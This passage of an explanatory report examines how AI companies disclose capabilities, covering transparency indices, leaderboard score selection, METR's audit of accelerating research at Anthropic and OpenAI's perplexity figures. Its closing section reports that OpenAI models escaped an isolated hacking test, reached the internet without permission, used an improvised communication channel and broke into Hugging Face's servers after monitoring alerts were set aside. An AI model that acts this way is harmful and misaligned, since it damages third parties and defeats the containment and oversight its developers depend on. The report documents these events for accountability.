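The small average change among those seven companies combines a gain of 47 points at IBM and Writer with a loss of 43 at Meta and OpenAI. The best evidence of a decline comes from comparing what a company disclosed about the same item in different years, because this doesn't depend on how anyone counts points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously put at 1.2 trillion tokens (a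 token is a word or part of a word). Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used and gave only their type and the total hours they ran. The most prominent companies became less open, but the headline figure exaggerates how much the industry as a whole changed.

### Grades for safety and information sharing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and focuses on safety. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. Meta received a D+; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each received a D; and DeepSeek and Mistral each received a D-.

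These grades have little to do with capability disclosure, and a company could publish all its test results and still get a poor one. Only two of the ten indicators behind the grades cover technical documents, namely the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot and its description of how the model should behave. Companies earn credit on most of the others by signing voluntary commitments, supporting safety laws or warning the public about extreme risks. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now.

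The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers evidence on risk assessment that lists what each company reported about its flagship model in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and manipulation of people. Anthropic and Google reported tests in all five. OpenAI and Meta left out manipulation, and xAI left out AI research. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported nothing in any area. Z.ai published one cybersecurity score, but to show its model's skill, not as part of a risk assessment.

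Closed American companies lead on reporting dangerous capabilities, while open-weight companies lead on the Transparency Index. Open-weight developers get most of their advantage on the index from describing data and compute. Releasing weights and reporting dangerous capabilities don't always go together, even within one company. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights but no technical report. Its newer model, Muse Spark, is closed, but Meta published a long report on its dangerous capabilities.

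Nobody knows why the top three companies lead. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about this. He wondered whether they do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been at it the longest, but declined to guess. Being American and closed is clearly not enough, since xAI is both and its overall score is close to DeepSeek's.

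Chinese companies may also disclose more to their government than to the public. They have to file details of their algorithms with regulators and pass security assessments before they launch some services. The Future of Life Institute suggests these requirements may partly explain why the companies make so few voluntary public commitments. The requirements don't explain the missing tests very well, because no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the extreme risks that American companies report on.

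### Public and non-profit builders

The Transparency Index leaves out universities, public bodies and non-profits because their practices "naturally differ" from those of profit-seeking companies. Some of these excluded developers would probably score very well. The Apertus models, built by Swiss public institutions, and the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI both come with their training data and code. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM released code that would let others train its model, and only IBM gave outsiders access to its data.

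IBM, a large listed company, earned all 34 points for describing what went into its model, so this openness is not limited to public and non-profit builders, which have no shareholders to please. IBM's model, like those of the Swiss institutions and the Allen Institute, is far from the largest. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million. Publishing how a $10 million model was made gives rivals very little, and the openness may help IBM sell Granite, which it advertises to businesses as a model they can trust.

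Mistral's history also suggests that commercial stakes matter. Its score fell from 55 to 18 when the researchers switched from assessing a small open-weight model to assessing a more ambitious closed one. But being behind doesn't make a company open. Midjourney disclosed nothing about its data or compute, even though it isn't competing to build the most capable general-purpose model. DeepSeek's R1 is a much stronger model than Granite, yet it earned four of the nine compute points, more than Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI combined.

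No public or non-profit developer is known to be building frontier models, so we can't directly test whether distance from the frontier or type of organisation better explains how much developers publish. OLMo is much smaller than the leading models, so its recipe may be of limited use to a company training one of them. For now, IBM's record is the best reason to think that distance from the frontier matters more. If it does, a public laboratory that caught up with the leading companies might become as secretive as they are, especially if its government saw the model as a strategic asset.

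### Choosing the best of many scores

A published score can be accurate and still mislead people if the developer picked it from many attempts. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model, and companies and journalists pay close attention to the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

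Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and their ratings differ only through luck, such as which users happened to vote. Suppose also that the errors follow a bell curve, with a typical error of one standard deviation. Each version then has a 97.4% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.974^27, or about 50%. The highest-rated version therefore has about an even chance of scoring at least 1.95 standard deviations above its true level, and its average excess is 2.0. If the typical error is 10 rating points, the company can advertise a rating about 20 points too high through luck alone.

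More votes would make the typical error smaller, but the best of 27 would still be too high by twice that error. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. With three equally good versions, the average excess falls to about 0.85 standard deviations. They also want the site to publish every score permanently, so that readers would know how many results there were, as Milgrom's buyer does.

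The versions a company tests differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. New votes after release should also correct a lucky rating, as long as the company releases the version it tested. The Arena didn't guarantee that the model on its public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

The Arena also favored closed developers by giving them more data. Every time a model appears, its developer can learn what users ask and which answers they prefer. Closed models received 61% of this data, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth of the total, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of it. When its share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the closed models' lead on the leaderboard may therefore have come from familiarity with the Arena's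 questions and its users' preferences.

Most of the authors work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena and began looking into it because its own model seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this in the paper. Their affiliation is a reason to be cautious about their account of how the site treated different companies, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best score. Cohere has not been fully open itself, since it declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index.

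### Private tests

Keeping test questions secret is a good way to stop models from memorizing the answers. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had kept private. If an outside group writes the questions and gives the same ones to every company, the results are hard to inflate and easy to compare.

Tests that a developer writes and keeps for itself are harder to evaluate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied partly on 41 real bugs from its own research and 20 problems that had each delayed its senior staff by at least a day. These tasks are realistic, probably more so than those in most public benchmarks. But nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tests or tell whether the company chose typical problems.

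A score near the maximum isn't very informative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models were close to the maximum on tests of this kind. A model that scores 96% might be only slightly better than one that scores 90%, or it might be able to do far harder tasks that the test doesn't include. Anthropic also said it had experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training, so a published cyber score may understate what a company could build, even when the score is accurate for the product.

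### Late, missing and incomplete reports

Some reports come out late or not at all. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after releasing the model, and British lawmakers asked whether the company had broken its public commitments. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI notes, although it did publish a shorter model card.

Customers can partly make up for a missing report by testing the product themselves. But they usually can't test a version without safeguards, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have all used such versions to measure dangerous abilities. If a chatbot refuses to answer questions about viruses, an ordinary user can't tell how well it could answer them. Missing reports are therefore most serious for dangerous abilities, which outsiders are least able to measure.

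A report published on time can still leave out a lot. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of its safety testing methods. Google also modified the new model after the final round of safety tests, although it described the changes. Human uplift trials, the most expensive tests, are disappearing. In these trials, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without help from an AI. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models it examined. Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI hasn't mentioned a randomized one since it released GPT-5.

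Outside testers could fill these gaps, but companies control what testers see and when. In the 2025 Transparency Index, only five of the 13 companies named the outside groups they had hired to evaluate risks. Google and OpenAI paid some of their testers, and other companies gave few details about whether their testers were free to publish what they found. Testers who need a company's permission and money to evaluate its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one, though this doesn't mean that these testers were dishonest.

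OpenAI is the only company that told the Future of Life Institute when outside testing takes place relative to internal deployment. It said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use within the company. The other companies may test earlier, or they may do the same without disclosing it.

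## Measurements from inside the companies

When a company's staff use a model for months before its release, they learn things about it that nobody outside can test. In November 2026, METR published measurements of hidden progress at Anthropic, and OpenAI published measurements of its own.

### A gap in months and a gap in capability

A model's internal-public gap in time is the period between the day most staff can use it and the day customers can. METR used the first date to put Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as its products, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. If a company never releases a model, the best substitute for the second date is the day a public model first scores as well on the same tests.

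The gap in capability is the difference in score, on a given day, between the company's best internal model and its best public one. It roughly equals the gap in time multiplied by the pace of progress. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some test, and it releases each one six months after staff start using it. The public is then about 5 points behind. If progress doubles to 20 points a year, the public falls 10 points behind, even with the same six-month delay. The company would have to cut the delay to three months to keep the gap at 5 points.

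The two measures also diverge because progress is uneven. One day after a breakthrough, a company is far ahead of its product in capability, but the gap in time is only a day. When the internal and released models both score near the maximum on a test, the scores also hide most of the difference between them.

In June 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that the company's internal models were not far ahead of those the public could use. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The gap between internal and public models may have grown in those 13 months, or it may have been large in mathematics and small elsewhere. Outsiders could check the olympiad answers but not Murati's remark, and neither is a measurement of the gap.

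### How METR studied Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. They presented their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR staff use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

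Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces METR's list of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, computing power, spending on AI agents, and measures of training efficiency. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

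Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It was therefore auditing Anthropic's records, so any error in the company's testing could have carried over into METR's results.

The records covered three recent models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also had data on a much older model, "Unreleased 2022". At the end of the study, METR's newest data point was at most a couple of months old.

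### How much faster progress became

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate was that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR's other estimates, and one from Anthropic, vary a lot.

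| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main result | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Data from before METR added the newest models |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies |
| METR's result for all developers | 1.4 | Models from Anthropic and its rivals |
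| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

The 95% interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also thought most of the alternative analyses fit the data about as well as the main one. If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any speedup to explain.

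*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's pace in those years was a quarter below normal, the 1.9-fold increase would be only about 1.4-fold compared with a normal period. The increase for all developers was also 1.4-fold. METR suggested that this may be lower than Anthropic's 1.9 because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

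Most, but not all, of METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The evidence for some acceleration on these tasks is fairly good, but the public evidence for a doubling is much weaker.

### The trend with and without internal models

According to Infobae, METR said its estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card because it had added data from newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend.

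According to thezvi, Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to believe that the company's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, though someone could argue this from the public models alone. Brinsa similarly reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

For example, if a series of models gains 10 points a year and then one scores 8 points above the trend, that model alone can't show whether the pace has changed. A model released six months later should score about 5 points higher still if this was a single jump, or about 10 points higher if the pace has doubled. Models 2, 3 and 4 gave METR this follow-up evidence before the public had it.

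### What caused the speedup

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. If the pace doubled, for example, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

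Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Employees answered them quickly, and it is hard to imagine how long a month's work would have taken without a tool you use every day. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give accurate estimates in similar surveys.

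Even an accurate answer of 12 wouldn't mean that the company was progressing 12 times as fast. Suppose a project's time is split evenly between writing code and waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes about 54% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI found a smaller effect. Its pace of progress had increased only a little on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But its researchers valued their coding agents. Asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

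### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

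The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but readers can't see which obstacles it considered or why it dismissed them. METR wasn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speedup, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

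Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods behind a speedup but a less convincing one for hiding evidence of its size, although Anthropic may not always be able to separate the two.

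In Milgrom's model of disclosure, a skeptical buyer has to know that something is missing. METR's right to report redactions partly solves this problem, because its readers know that evidence is missing and which conclusions depend on it. They still can't tell whether they would have interpreted that evidence as METR did. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

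Redactions mattered less in an earlier project. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That study was about whether agents might act against their developers, so it may have required fewer details about how the companies improve their models.

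The public version of a document can give a different impression from the private one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate there at just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

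The difference could matter for safety decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's independence has limits too. It is funded by donations, and Mother Jones reports that none of its staff owned Anthropic shares at the time, but one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives a similar offer would have to leave the project. METR also needs companies' permission for access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the study, and evidence of rapid progress can attract investors, though it can also attract regulators.

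### METR's update on public models

Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured the time horizons of publicly available models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

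Public models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are also a reason for caution about the Anthropic result, because the AECI mainly measures tasks with clear answers.

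Neither study is a direct test of the other. Hours of human work can't be converted into points on Anthropic's index, and a steady doubling of time horizons could be compatible with a speedup on the AECI. But the public study is much easier to challenge, because nobody outside Anthropic and METR can recalculate results from the redacted evidence. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the public study's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual time horizons were less reliable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

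### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first main stage of training. Later stages teach them to follow instructions and work through problems.

To calculate log-perplexity, testers show the model a text one token at a time. At each step they record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens:

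log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.8, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code. The table adds the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

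| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Expected future level | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The differences look small, but each applies to every token. OpenAI also cautioned that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

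In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR analyzed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A six-month delay before release would have left the public 0.011 behind at the old pace, but would leave them 0.078 behind at the new one, almost as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gap in capability between internal and public models could therefore grow much larger even if the delay before release stayed the same.

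The sevenfold increase doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but most of its gains came from later training and from learning to reason before answering, which log-perplexity doesn't measure. The recent change looks more dramatic because progress on this measure was slow during a period when the models improved a lot.

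The slope may also be partly an artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how its models divide text into tokens. If it didn't correct for this, the change could hide some of the earlier progress.

OpenAI attributes the recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR, by contrast, ruled out faster growth in compute at Anthropic and thought AI was the main cause. The companies may differ, but OpenAI and METR also measured different things.

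### Why the figures can't be compared across companies

Log-perplexity is an average loss per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. This difference between equally good models is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem.

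The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI used its own code, which it is unlikely to give to Anthropic or Google for testing. A model trained mostly on code would also do better on this sample than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. Companies could agree on a shared text, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of any text is unpredictable. Equal drops in the score could therefore represent very different gains. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.89 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error, while going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half.

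OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and to exceed them only when they have better ways to monitor their models. No other company's figures are currently available for comparison, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI said it hesitated to publish because the figures show competitors where it stands. But they reveal little about its methods, which fits the pattern of companies publishing results and hiding how they achieved them.

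### Proofs from unreleased models

Mathematical proofs are unusual in that outsiders can fully check them even if the company keeps the model that produced them secret. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Solutions to questions its staff had long thought about then began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

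Anyone with the expertise can check such a proof line by line, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a suitable formal language. The result doesn't depend on the company's reputation or testing methods. A correct proof of an open problem can't be a memorized answer or a lucky score, such as the best of 27 chatbot ratings.

A proof shows only that the system succeeded at least once. A model that solves half of the open problems it tries and one that solves one in a thousand could both produce the same proof. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how many problems the company tried, how much computing power it used and how much its mathematicians helped. Mother Jones reported that in November 2026, one of Anthropic's in-house mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Outsiders can't learn how many failed attempts preceded that proof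 just by checking it.

A published proof produced by an AI system helps to date a capability, because the system must have had it by the day the company published the result. Outsiders can then count the months until a public model solves similar problems. The problems must be new, because later models may have learned the original proof during training. This count is a minimum, since the company could have had the capability long before it published the proof.

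### What a researcher using only public models would get wrong

The most obvious mistake outsiders can make is to underestimate what the best models can do. Anthropic tests how well its models could substitute for its own researchers. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic may have kept Model 2 private because it specialized the model for internal work, in which case the gap may be smaller on other tasks. Staff may also get more out of the same model than customers do, because they can use far more computing power.

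Release dates can distort how fast progress appears. Suppose staff start using two models 12 months apart, and the company releases the first after two months and the second after five. The releases are then 15 months apart, so progress looks 20% slower than it was. If the company shortened its delays instead, progress would look faster than it was. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by using the dates when staff got access.

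Public models are also a selected group. If companies shelve models that turn out badly, researchers see only the successes and may overestimate how reliably more computing power produces a better model. They may underestimate this if companies hold back their strongest models. Researchers who don't know how many models a company shelved, or why, can't correct for either error.

Internal data can also make AI look less capable than public tests suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This would give the agents a time horizon of roughly two to four hours on real research work, compared with up to 27 hours for public models on METR's tasks, though the two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Naam, in *The Most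 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that benchmarks favor tidy tasks and greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Someone who relied on public benchmarks could underestimate the companies' best models and still overestimate how much of a researcher's job those models can do.

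## Leaks, incidents and insiders

METR could measure progress at Anthropic only because the company gave it access. The public has also learned about unreleased models in ways their developers didn't plan, through a misconfigured website, a break-in at another company and staff who spoke out. The important facts in each case are when the developer knew something, when and how outsiders learned it, and what the developer still hasn't published.

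### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as a new precaution, the company spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on February 24, 2026. Anthropic did not tell the public, and the most capable model in its risk report that month was the older Claude Opus 4.6.

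Details of an unreleased Anthropic model came out by accident on March 26. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the company had left the material in an unsecured data store. Two security researchers examined the files at the request of Nolan's magazine. According to Quartz, one of them counted nearly 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that had never appeared on its public pages. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up a content management tool and closed access after the magazine called.

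The files included two versions of a draft announcement of the model, which differed only in the model's name, Mythos or Capybara (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the model existed, called it "a step change" in performance and said that some customers were already trying it.

On April 7 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model that it wasn't making generally available. The public had learned of the model 30 days after staff began using it, and got detailed results 12 days after that. The leak probably made little difference to the timing, because Anthropic was already drafting an announcement. Nearly all the information outsiders could use to judge the model came from the card rather than the leak.

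The card covers tests in areas including hacking, programming, mathematics and biology. Anthropic found that the model had improved more than the company's earlier trend would predict. It concluded that AI-accelerated research hadn't caused the jump, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The card also gives examples of how the model fell short of Anthropic's research staff, but describes the training data only in general terms.

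### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos because of the model's skill at hacking. In the company's tests, Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity.

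Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models, didn't require this decision. It judged that the risk of a catastrophe remained low. The decision was therefore discretionary, and outsiders can't check it against a rule the company had published in advance.

A shortage of computing power could have led to the same decision. A company without enough chips to offer a model widely might limit it to a few customers and present the limit as caution. This would explain the small number of partners, but it doesn't explain the terms very well, because Anthropic could have rationed the model and still let each partner use its share for anything. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how much computing power the model uses and how much Anthropic had to spare.

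Some also suspect that secrecy serves as marketing, since calling a product "too dangerous to release" makes it sound impressive. The Blaze compared Mythos with GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019 with a warning that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. Later models have far surpassed GPT-2. This is a good reason to be skeptical when developers predict harm, but a weaker reason to doubt that Mythos can find software flaws, because the makers of the software can confirm whether a flaw is real. The partners also included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and have little reason to support an inflated claim, though Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

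Confirmed flaws, like published proofs, show only the model's successes. To judge how dangerous the model was, outsiders would also need to know how many of the flaws it reported were false alarms, and how many of the real ones an older, public model could find with the same computing power and expert help. If an older model could find most of them, withholding the new one would protect very little.

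Some Anthropic staff have rejected the marketing charge in more general terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

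These statements are fairly good evidence that the fear is sincere, especially when they come from someone who had just given up his job, but they don't show that any particular claim about a model is accurate. A company can be sincerely afraid of its model and still benefit from saying so. Outsiders probably can't work out the mix of motives behind the Mythos decision, but they can ask for the false-alarm rates and comparisons, which would be informative whatever the motives were.

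### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment while OpenAI tested how well they could hack. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

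| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices models in training using the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 5 | Staff open a security incident after an outage, make repairs and later resume testing | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | The models break into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing | Nothing |
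| July 16 | OpenAI is still unaware of its role | Hugging Face reports an attack by unknown AI agents |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads staff to their own models | No change |
| July 21 | The investigation continues | OpenAI admits its models did it, and mentions an unreleased one |
| August 5 | The investigation continues | OpenAI staff describe events since May at a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI finishes its technical report | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

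About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and OpenAI's public admission. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its models to the break-in, so most of the delay was in understanding what was happening. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI says that an internal team saw this, but that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the models' improvised communication channel or grasp its significance. Both accounts can be true, so what a company must disclose under a promise to report what it knows depends a lot on which employees' knowledge counts.

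OpenAI's first statement left out the warning signs. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, but Hugging Face had already detected and reported the attack. The public learned more from unnamed employees. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Reuters learned that there had been warning signs before the break-in, and an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped from test environments before. OpenAI confirmed in late August that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

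OpenAI also changed its description of the unreleased model. On July 21 it called it a "pre-release model" even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. That wording suggested a future product, but a week later OpenAI called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites a person who said there was a third model, also unreleased, which hadn't gone through some of the usual training. OpenAI's August account attributes the break-in to only two models.

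### What the break-in showed about the hidden model

The public might never have heard of the research model without the break-in. It was one of several models that OpenAI began training in May and June with no plan to release. Apollo Research had expected companies to keep some of their most advanced systems to themselves.

The break-in was also evidence of what the models could do outside a benchmark. People familiar with the attack told Business Standard that even a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks to do what took the models hours. According to Axios, the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one.

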